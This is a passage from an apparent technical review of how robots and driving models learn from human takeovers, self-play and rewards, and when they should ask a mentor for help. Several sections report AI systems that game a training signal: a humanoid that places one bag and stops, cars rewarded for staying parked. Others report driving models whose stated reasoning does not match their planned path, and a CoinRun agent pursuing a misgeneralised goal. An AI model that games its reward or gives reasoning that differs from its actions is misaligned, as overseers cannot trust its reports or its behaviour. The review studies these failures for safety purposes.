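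The researchers also capped the stored data at 500 episodes and compared five rules for choosing which to delete. Only one rule, deleting the episodes with the least human intervention first, matched the results of keeping everything. Liu and colleagues suggest that the remaining episodes cover a wider range of situations, which would help with rare events. But if a rare event occurs and the operator doesn't intervene, that episode will be among the first deleted.

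### π∗0.6: judging the robot's own attempts

Sirius copies whatever the robot did when nobody intervened, apart from those last two seconds. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, judges the robot's actions by their results instead. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its method, Recap, which improves a vision-language-action model. This is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Each round of training has four steps:

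1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
3. A program uses the predictions to work out whether each action led to more or less progress than expected.
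4. The policy learns from all the actions, good and bad, with a label that tells it which are which.

The measure in step 3 is called the advantage. If V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, then

advantage = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

Suppose the value function predicts that 200 steps remain. If 50 steps later it predicts 120, the advantage is −120 + 200 − 50 = 30, and the robot is ahead of schedule. If it instead predicts 180, the advantage is −30, perhaps because the robot has dropped something.

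Actions above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive. The policy then minimises

−log π(a|o, ℓ) − α · log π(a|I, o, ℓ)

where o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, I is the label and α is a weight. The policy therefore learns to imitate actions both with and without the label. In practice, the researchers simply leave the label out of 30% of the examples. When the robot is at work, it always receives the positive label, which steers it towards the kind of action that used to go better than expected.

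Physical Intelligence's own account, *π∗0.6* (2025), explains why judging actions by their results helps. A robot that grips the filter handle of an espresso machine at the wrong angle may later struggle to insert it. Sirius would discard two seconds of the struggle and keep the bad grip as normal behaviour. A good value function should drop at the grip itself, so the policy can learn which action caused the trouble.

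Corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts correct inconsistently and that taking over disrupts the robot's work. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it hasn't found, and rely on the robot's own attempts for finer improvements such as speed.

### What the corrections contributed

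Amin and colleagues compared Recap with the same pretrained model after extra training on demonstrations of each task. Recap more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

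These gains come from both corrections and the robot's own attempts. For espresso, the researchers collected 429 episodes with corrections and 414 without. Two rounds of training on T-shirts and shorts used no corrections, and successful folds per hour still rose by 50%. The robot had become nearly as fast as the expert, which made useful corrections hard to give.

The conference version, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), adds a test that removes the robot's own attempts but keeps demonstrations and corrections. The robot did worse on T-shirts and shorts without the attempts. This result is hard to interpret because the 2025 version describes the task as using no corrections. None of the main comparisons removes only the corrections, which would directly test live guidance.

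Another experiment targeted a single failure. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and the researchers always laid the shirt out in a way that the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

It is unclear whether corrections helped. The main text of both versions attributes the result to the robot's own attempts alone, but an appendix to the 2025 version lists about 1,000 unaided attempts and another 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment. The result shows that the whole method can remove a known failure, but not whether a person needs to intervene. The failure was also common by design, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare failures.

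### A humanoid that learned to stop after one bag

In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted Recap to a humanoid robot that restocks crisps. In a replica supermarket, the robot had to take a bag from a box on a trolley, turn to a shelf and put the bag there. The team started with GR00T N1.6, a publicly available pretrained policy, and tested each version on 50 attempts.

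| Policy | Success | 95% confidence interval | Most bags in a row without a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple training on demonstrations | 0% | not given | 0 |
| Better data, cameras and control | 32% | 21–46% | 4 |
| After one round of Recap | 42% | 29–56% | 1 |
| After two rounds of Recap | 22% | 13–35% | 1 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary engineering, such as choosing consistent demonstrations and adding cameras to the robot's wrists. The gain from the first round of Recap could be due to chance. The drop after the second round is stronger evidence of a real change, though those intervals also overlap slightly.

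Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect that the robot's own attempts came to dominate the data, so the more varied human demonstrations lost influence. Their measurements of how far the robot strayed from the demonstrated states support this explanation. The humanoid also balances and shifts its feet, so the same situation rarely looks exactly the same twice, which makes the advantage harder to estimate. The study was also much smaller than Amin and colleagues', with 116 robot attempts over both rounds, 75 of which failed.

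The last column of the table shows a different problem. Before Recap, the robot could place four bags in a row, but afterwards it placed one and stopped, because the value function gave its highest value to a bag on the shelf. It scored turning back to the trolley as lost progress, so those movements got negative labels. The success rate did not reveal this because it counted single bags. Like the cars that learned to stand still, the robot followed a training signal that left out part of the job.

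### Replaying simulated crashes for a driver

In the robot studies, a person may watch for hours between useful takeovers. *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reduces the waiting by using a simulator to find failures. The driving model, also called CoReVLA, drives by itself in simulated traffic until it crashes or gets stuck. The simulator then replays the situation, and a human driver wearing a virtual-reality headset watches the model drive and takes over when danger arises.

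Each takeover produces a pair of actions for the same scene x, the driver's action y⁺ and the action y⁻ that the model had chosen. The model learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, a method that engineers also use to train chatbots on human choices. It reduces the loss

−log σ(β · [g(x, y⁺) − g(x, y⁻)])

where g is the model's score for an action, β controls how strongly the difference in scores counts, and σ turns that difference into a probability between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the model scores both actions equally, 0.13 if it scores the driver's action 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Nobody has to write a reward, and the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. But the loss contains no measure of how good the driver's action was, only that it should score higher than the model's.

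In one scene, a car ahead changed lanes in the rain and revealed a broken-down vehicle. The original model kept its speed and braked too late, while the refined model changed lanes in time. In another, a pedestrian stepped out from roadside bushes. The human driver had already slowed down because the bushes could hide someone. After training, the model also slowed down in a different test scene, where a pedestrian ran out in front of a stopped vehicle. In both cases the hazard came from outside the car, so corrections can teach a model to respond to such rare events once a simulator has produced them.

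The driver probably had an advantage over someone on an ordinary road, since a replay gives them reason to expect trouble.

After this training, CoReVLA's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on Dev10, a subset of the Bench2Drive driving benchmark. If Dev10 contains ten scenarios, as its name suggests, the model went from two successes to five. Fang and colleagues list higher scores for CoReVLA than for its rivals, but most of the rivals were not tested on Dev10. The comparison also lacks a version of the model that only imitated the same takeovers, so the benefit of using preferences is unknown.

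### Why a late takeover is a poor example

Drivers on real roads can't replay a situation. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers from cars driving in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai in *Improving While Deployed*. Each time a driver took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. The driving model plans the car's path for the next six seconds, so the simplest way to train it is to have it copy the path the car actually took.

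Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 40 metres from an obstacle. Braking at 1.25 m/s² would stop it just in time. If the driver waits 2.5 seconds for the model to react, only 15 metres remain, and the car needs to brake at 3.3 m/s². The recorded path therefore contains 2.5 seconds at constant speed, followed by hard braking. A model that copies this path learns to respond late and abruptly, even though the driver prevented a crash.

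The Tempe crash is an extreme example, since a model that copied the operator would learn to brake 0.7 seconds after hitting someone. If her braking were moved 2.5 seconds earlier, it would start 1.8 seconds before the impact.

Ren and colleagues do something similar. For each moment, they create five versions of the driver's correction that begin between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. An earlier correction isn't always better, since the driver may have taken over needlessly, and some shifted paths left the road on a sharp bend. The researchers therefore add the model's own 32 planned paths and three random variations of each. A second network, the scorer, learns to rank all the candidates.

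The scorer's training has two parts. One teaches it to favour the candidate closest to the path the car really took, with the loss

−λ · ln p(closest candidate)

where p is the probability that the scorer assigns to that candidate. The weight λ is 1 in normal driving and 0.1 in the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is a doubtful guide. The other part applies only in those six seconds:

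ln(1 + e^(s_recorded − s_others))

Here s_recorded is the score of the recorded path and s_others is a kind of average score for the alternatives. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores 1 point above the alternatives and 0.31 if it scores 1 point below them. This trains the scorer to treat the path before a takeover as probably poor, without a label showing which alternative was right.

A candidate replaces the recorded path as a training example only within those six seconds, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This happened for about a third of the examples. The driving model then learns to copy the revised set.

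### The results against imitation

Ren and colleagues tested the models on 596 difficult scenarios, which they rebuilt as 3D simulations from takeover recordings kept out of training. The table covers the 587 scenarios that ran properly for every method.

| Situation | Original model | Copying the takeovers | Revised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
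| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenarios | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Plain copying helped overall, so even flawed takeovers contain useful information. The revised examples left 108 failures instead of 145, about a quarter fewer. Copying scored below the original model in two situations, by about five scenarios in one and one scenario in the other, and these differences could be chance.

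Other tests support the explanation about timing. The success rate was 75.3% with only one early version of each correction and 81.5% with all five. But shifting corrections wasn't enough by itself, as success fell to 73.2% when the researchers removed the random variations of the model's own paths. It also fell slightly, to 79.4%, when they used the scorer to replace examples throughout the car's own driving whenever a candidate scored higher.

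In one rebuilt scene, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original model braked at up to 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the new model braked earlier and harder, at up to 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time. The simulated traffic repeats recorded movements whatever the car does, so these results do not show how other road users would react to the new behaviour.

### Failures that nobody noticed

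Fang and colleagues treat each takeover as a sign of a rare, difficult scenario. The road data only partly support this. In Ren and colleagues' original logs, about 36% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as missing a right turn, 34% concerned lane changes, and only 22% concerned avoiding obstacles. Many takeovers were responses to ordinary shortcomings that drivers often encounter, and some were unnecessary. Ren and colleagues plan to generate artificial scenarios for extremely rare cases, which suggests that 11,162 takeovers were not enough to cover them.

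Takeovers also flag only the mistakes a person noticed. If a car passes too close to a cyclist while the driver is looking elsewhere, the driver does not take over, and the car does not save the minute around the event. If the driver takes over for another reason 20 seconds later, the close pass is in the recording, but training treats it as normal driving and gives it full weight.

Sirius also keeps the mistakes that the operator doesn't correct, but the extra weight on corrections partly offsets them. Suppose the gripper comes too close to a technician's hand 100 times and the operator notices 27 of these, matching the 27% of very rare items that players found in the luggage-screening game. With the weights from the earlier example and recordings of equal length, the corrections have a total weight of 27 × 5 = 135, and the uncorrected mistakes, which the policy will copy, have a total weight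 of 73 × 0.53 = 39. The two totals would be equal if the operator missed about 90 of the 100. If the operator misses all of them, the robot learns only from examples in which it carried on.

Some of the other methods depend less on a person's attention. CoReVLA's simulator detects every crash, but a close pass triggers a replay only if it ends in a crash or a deadlock. In Recap, people judge each attempt by its outcome, which gives them another chance to catch a mistake. But someone who checks whether a shirt is well folded may still approve an attempt in which the arm nearly hit a bystander.

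The test results can have the same gap. All 596 of Ren and colleagues' scenarios came from takeovers, so the success rate measures progress only on failures that drivers noticed. A model could improve on all of them and still pass cyclists too closely. Engineers could find such failures by searching recorded driving for rare scenes, whether or not anyone took over.

They could also estimate how many failures drivers miss by adding an independent check, such as a program that detects near misses from the car's sensors. Suppose drivers took over in 60 failures, the program flagged 50, and 30 were on both lists. Drivers caught 30 of the program's 50, or 60%, so the total is probably about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two lists contain 80 different failures, which leaves about 20 that neither caught. The true number will be higher if drivers and sensors tend to miss the same failures, as they might at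 night or in heavy rain.

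## Driving agents trained without live guidance

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, searches its driving logs for rare scenes, whether or not anyone took over from the car. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that the company built this way. If such recordings were enough to teach a car to handle rare situations, nobody would have to supervise its training. Engineers can also train a car with recordings and a written reward, or with a reward and a vast amount of simulated driving.

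### Rare scenes from millions of miles of driving

Xu and colleagues looked for scenes in 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists and debris on the road. Software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in each log, so simple rules could find many of the scenes, such as a vehicle cutting across the car's path. Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, searched for unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, this search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one in every 3,000 miles driven.

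The published dataset contains 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long. One shows a flock of birds in the road and another a falling scooter. The rate of one mile in 3,000 covers all the categories together, so any particular kind of event is much rarer. Liu and Feng put the rate of fatal events at one per 100 million miles, and at that rate the logs in the trial had only about a 6% chance of containing one.

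To test driving models on these scenes, trained raters scored three possible paths for the next five seconds from 0 to 10. They took off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns the rating of a path it matches, reduced if it strays too far:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance between the two paths divided by the distance allowed. A path that exceeds the allowed distance by 20% keeps 63% of the rating. The final score uses the best match and never falls below 4.

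Xu and colleagues list six models from the 2025 challenge, with average scores between 7.54 and 7.99. These averages make the models look better than they are because even a complete failure scores 4. A model that scored 9 in 80% of scenes and failed completely in the other 20% would average 8.0.

Training on the rare scenes raised a baseline model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22. The training set's 2,037 segments cover many kinds of event, with few examples of each. Poutine, the highest-scoring of the six models, also used reinforcement learning with the raters' scores as its reward, so people's judgements shaped its behaviour even though nobody supervised its training live.

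The test also leaves out rare situations that a model causes itself. Each model proposes a path from a position the recorded car had reached, so it never has to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes.

### Models that do not follow their own reasoning

Many newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Their designers hope general knowledge will help in scenes that demonstrations seldom cover. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested this on KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 uncommon scenes recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

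The best model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06 on a score that compares its path with several possible manoeuvres. Most models averaged between 3 and 5, which corresponds to faults such as ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. Driving models that reasoned generally scored higher than those that did not, but AutoVLA, which reasoned, scored below two of the three models without reasoning.

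The written reasoning often did not match the planned path. For example, the reasoning might describe slowing down and steering left around a closed lane, while the planned path goes straight on at the same speed. Wagner and colleagues found at least one such mismatch in 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, and in 86% for Alpamayo 2. The measure is strict because four steering and acceleration actions all have to match. If each matched 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in only 41% of scenes.

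When a model's reasoning and its planned path disagreed, the reasoning usually described the better action, and computing a new path from the stated actions often improved the result. In some rare scenes, then, the models could already describe a suitable response but did not turn it into the right movement. More demonstrations may not be the best way to fix this. The mismatch also means that a car's explanations may be a poor guide to how safely it drives.

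### Imitation with a simple safety reward

An earlier Waymo study combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. It maximises

expected total reward + λ · average of log π(a|s) over the human driving

The right-hand term favours the actions the human drivers took, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in scenes like those in the recordings, but the reward has more influence in unfamiliar ones.

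Because imitation covers ordinary driving, the reward only has to cover safety. It is the sum of two numbers:

- **Distance to other vehicles:** min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest one.
- **Distance to the road edge:** e − 1, limited to between −2 and 0, where e is how many metres the car is inside the edge.

A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle gets −0.6 for its distance from vehicles, while one that stays at least a metre from vehicles and edges gets 0 for both distances.

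Lu and colleagues also chose which scenes to train on. They used about 86,000 human-labeled examples to train a classifier that predicts whether a Waymo planning program would crash or nearly crash in a scene. They then ranked 4 million scenes by predicted difficulty. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10%. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

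| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Progress in all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, adding the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the best imitation method. Across all scenes, it brought no improvement over that method, and the car made less progress. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from driving less, as in the extreme case of the parked cars in the takeover studies. Caution probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because with a small extra reward for progress, the car covered much more of its route without a major loss of safety.

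The simulator also penalised cautious driving unfairly. Other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could run into a car that had slowed down. These collisions made up 15 of the 40 failures examined for the combined method, compared with 6 of 40 for the best imitation method.

Training only on the hardest 1% of scenes raised the failure rate in such scenes from 2.59% to 3.61% for the combined method and from 5.79% to 7.66% for behaviour cloning. A policy apparently needs many examples of less extreme driving to learn to handle extreme cases.

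### 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of itself

Reward alone did badly in that study but can do much better with more experience. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy at Apple without any human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). They used self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the simulator, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves.

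The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The run costs under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km.

A training run this large includes many rare events. It contains a trillion steps, and an episode lasts at most 1,200, so there are at least 830 million episodes if each road user's trip counts as one. An event that happens once in 10,000 episodes would occur at least 83,000 times in the run, but would have only a 2% chance of appearing in 200 demonstrations.

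Most of the trillion steps are uneventful, so the training algorithm discards about 80% of them. It keeps the steps that went noticeably better or worse than the critic predicted, so nobody has to decide by hand which data count as rare. In a shorter training run without this filter, the agents ran out of time on up to 5% of their goals.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made the traffic unpredictable. Each agent has its own randomly chosen reward weights, which other agents cannot see. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. An ordinary agent therefore practices handling other agents' unexpected behavior as well as its own mistakes.

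The finished policy outscored the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, by 94.7 to 88.3 on CARLA, 93.8 to 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.2 to 94.3 on Waymax. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes from real traffic. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

The researchers were more generous to the policy on CARLA, where a fifth of its recorded violations involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. They attribute these violations to the benchmark and argue that a policy could prevent them only by overfitting to that scenario. Some may have been physically unavoidable, but people do step into the road without looking, and a car has to be ready for it.

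In a separate test, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. Every other road user was a copy of the same policy, set to drive cautiously. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and made each car appear 10 cm larger on every side. The result shows that careful copies can share a road almost without accidents, which is much easier than driving among people. The figure is therefore not comparable with American drivers' average of about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police.

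### Learning to drive among people

A policy trained by driving among copies of itself, known as self-play, can develop habits that suit the copies but confuse everyone else. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* by placing a self-play car among replays of human traffic. The car caused a collision in 2.1% of the nine-second scenes.

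They then added a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. The share of scenes with a collision caused by the car fell to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a rival model that had imitated 52 days of driving. However, the car left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, and the share of scenes it completed safely stayed at 97%.

Thirty minutes of human data is only 200 nine-second scenes, too few to include many rare events. The car probably learned conventions, such as when to wait for others, from this data and got its experience of dangerous situations from self-play.

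Gigaflow's results may also be hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to use the same broad approach for cars in Tartu, Estonia, but the resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

### How many crashes a reward allows

All of these agents need someone to write a suitable reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents simple tests for reward functions. One test compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of nine published reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total reward than the parked car.

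Another test finds the crash rate at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. If p is the probability of a successful trip, that point satisfies

value of parking = p · value of success + (1 − p) · value of a crash

If p is the probability of finishing a trip without a crash, and crashes happen halfway through a trip, the average distance between crashes is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of the trip. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

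Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, used a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Parking is worth 0, so p is 0.5, or one crash for every successful trip. If trips are 10 km long, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car covers more than 15 km between crashes. The penalty would have to be about 83,000 points to raise that threshold to the American average of 829,000 km. They kept the reward simple to isolate the effect of the human data, and did not propose it for real cars.

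Gigaflow's reward is more detailed. An agent earns 1 point for each goal or waypoint it reaches, and loses points for leaving the road, running red lights, uncomfortable acceleration and reversing. It also earns small amounts for keeping to its lane and moving forward. A collision costs

α + 0.1v

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. The cautious setting uses α = 3.

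The criticism also applies to the self-play reward. On a 3 km trip at 10 m/s with no waypoints, a cautious agent would earn 1 point for reaching the goal and 0.75 for moving, or 1.75 in total. If it crashed halfway, it would lose 4 points after earning about 0.4 for moving, which leaves −3.6. Parking is worth almost nothing, so the reward passes the first test. But driving breaks even with parking when the odds of finishing without a crash are 3.6 to 1.75, or about 2.1 to 1, which is equivalent to one crash every 8 km.

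The policy still drove far more safely than the break-even point because that point is only the worst safety record at which the rewards would still offset the penalties. In Gigaflow, an agent can nearly always reach its goal without crashing, so even a modest penalty makes crashes worth avoiding. The size of the penalty matters more when driving safely takes longer.

If the same car approaches a parked bus that might hide a pedestrian, slowing down would delay it by ten seconds, or 33 steps. With a discount of γ = 0.999 per step, the delay lowers the value of a goal just ahead by about 0.033 points. Hitting the pedestrian would lose the car 4 points plus the 1 point for the goal, or 5 in all. Slowing down raises the expected reward only if it removes a collision risk of at least 0.033/5, or about 1 in 150. If a pedestrian steps out once in 1,000 times, the expected reward is higher when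 the car keeps up its speed. More simulated practice would only help the agent learn this choice more precisely.

The designers had a similar problem with traffic lights. If a red light is long, an agent can gain more by reaching its goal sooner than it loses by running the light. They limited red lights in training to ten seconds so that waiting would always be the better choice.

A much larger crash penalty is also risky, because an agent that crashes often early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also found that all eight research teams that described how they wrote their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error. An engineer who works this way sees mainly common faults and may miss an incorrect trade-off in a rare situation.

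### What the simulator must already contain

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared their agents with any trained on human takeovers, so their results do not show which method works better. Both groups do make a strong case that a car can learn to handle some rare situations without a supervisor. For self-play, that case depends on whether the simulator includes the situation, models its consequences realistically and counts its harm in the reward.

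Gigaflow gives the policy the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so a policy trained there gets no practice with classification errors like those before the Tempe crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that a working car would need a much more realistic simulation of its sensors.

Gigaflow also lacks many of the scenes in Waymo's dataset, such as flooded roads and workers directing traffic by hand. Adding a flood would not be enough unless the agent were also penalized for driving into it. Without a penalty, those steps would not stand out in the critic's estimates, and the filter could discard them along with the ordinary driving.

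The simulator's rare events must also reflect real driving rather than errors in the simulator. Once the policy rarely failed, most of the remaining road departures came from map errors, including gaps less than a millimetre wide between lanes. Although nobody guided the agents as they learned, the researchers still had to watch videos of crashes and road departures to separate programming errors from bad driving.

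Self-play produced situations that nobody had scripted, such as gridlock and cars turning around to avoid an accident. These arose from road users and rules already in the simulator. The designers had to add inattentive drivers and sudden braking themselves, which they could do because they knew real drivers behave this way. Even a trillion steps of training will not include an event that the simulator cannot produce.

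## Letting the machine decide when a person is needed

No simulator covers every situation, so a machine will meet some for the first time after deployment. People are poor at watching constantly for rare problems, so the machine could instead work alone and call a person when it does not recognise its situation. The calls must be few enough to save people's attention and early enough to prevent harm.

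### When a few questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine whether any rule for calling can meet both conditions. By a catastrophe they mean any harm that nobody can repair. At each of T time steps, the agent observes its situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. If μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, the agent's chance of getting through all T steps is

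μ(x₁, y₁) · μ(x₂, y₂) · … · μ(x_T, y_T)

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus its own. The aim is for both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The agent never observes μ, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

Trial and error alone cannot achieve this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart before it is too late.

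Even with a mentor, the agent must apply old answers to new situations, because it will rarely meet exactly the same one twice. Plaut and colleagues assume this works when the situations are similar. If the agent is in situation x and uses the mentor's answer for x′, the risk changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. They call this local generalisation.

The assumption is not enough. For any rule under which the share of questions shrinks to zero, Plaut and colleagues construct tasks in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough. In a small version of their construction, x is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is split into 10,000 equal sections. Within each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000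 in the middle, averaging 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another.

An agent that acts a million times and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer. It has to guess in those sections, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong, so its chance of getting through is roughly e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor's chance is 100%.

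The agent can do much better if the mentor's answers follow a learnable pattern. Suppose the mentor says to press on when a gear is tilted less than some angle and to regrip when it is tilted more. Once the agent has heard "press" at 4° and "regrip" at 6°, only the angles in between are in doubt. In general, the agent must know a set of rules that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough that the agent could learn the right rule if mistakes were harmless. The usual measures of this simplicity are the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, which describe how freely the rules can assign answers to situations. At least one of them must be finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not cluster too heavily in a few places.

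Under these conditions, the agent can use an ordinary learning method that asks now and then at random and proposes an action at every step. Before acting, the agent finds the most similar situation in which the mentor gave that same answer. If its distance is more than ε, the agent asks again. The added risk over all T steps, compared with the mentor's, is then at most

L · ε · M

where M is the expected number of steps at which the proposed action differs from the mentor's. Learning keeps M small, and asking limits the cost of each mistake to Lε. If ε shrinks at the right rate as T grows, both the added risk and the share of questions approach zero. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe.

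The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly, though. In the 2025 paper, the limit on the number of questions is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with 100. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, unless a network first reduces it to a short description. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely and become self-sufficient, but it does not guarantee that a robot's supervisor will have few questions to answer in the first million steps.

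### What the theory assumes of the mentor

The mentor follows a fixed rule and answers every question before the agent acts. The mentor need not be the best possible guide, but the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid those uses.

Waymo's driverless taxis can also request help from remote assistants, who answer questions about a scene but do not train the car. In January 2026, one of the taxis stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", according to the NTSB, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

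A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company traced part of that problem to a software fault that let cars slow or stop for a bus and then keep going. In the January case, the car stopped and requested guidance in time, but the answer it received was wrong. Under the theory, the car's regret was zero because it did what its mentor would have done.

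### An agent that asked after it had missed the coin

The theory also assumes that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several such measures in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent had learned a goal that matched the real one only in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

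Another agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor and supplied one action per question. The researchers ran each version on 1,000 levels.

Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its action, for example when the probability of its preferred action was unusually low compared with training. They tried five such measures, which worked about equally well, and with each one the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it reached the coin. They do not report what share of the questions came too late. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same number of questions.

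They then tried Deep SVDD, a network that learns to place familiar observations close to a central point, so that an observation's distance from this point measures how unusual it is. With the screen image as input, it did barely better than the measures of doubt, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels. With the agent's internal activity as input, it did better, but only about as well as asking at random, and its questions showed no connection with the appearance of the coin.

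Random asking probably succeeded because it spread the questions over the whole level. If the coin is within reach for 20 steps and the agent asks at 10% of steps, it has an 88% chance of asking in time. Random asking works less well for short events. If a technician's hand is 0.6 seconds from a robot's gripper and the robot makes ten decisions per second, it has only six steps in which to ask, and its chance of asking in time falls to 47%. The robot would also ask about one question per second for as long as it operated.

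To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two networks on the test levels to choose when to request help. Engineers can't normally do this, since they don't know in advance what will be unfamiliar. Both networks did far better than every other method. The network given the screen image requested help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's internal activity requested help at 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay.

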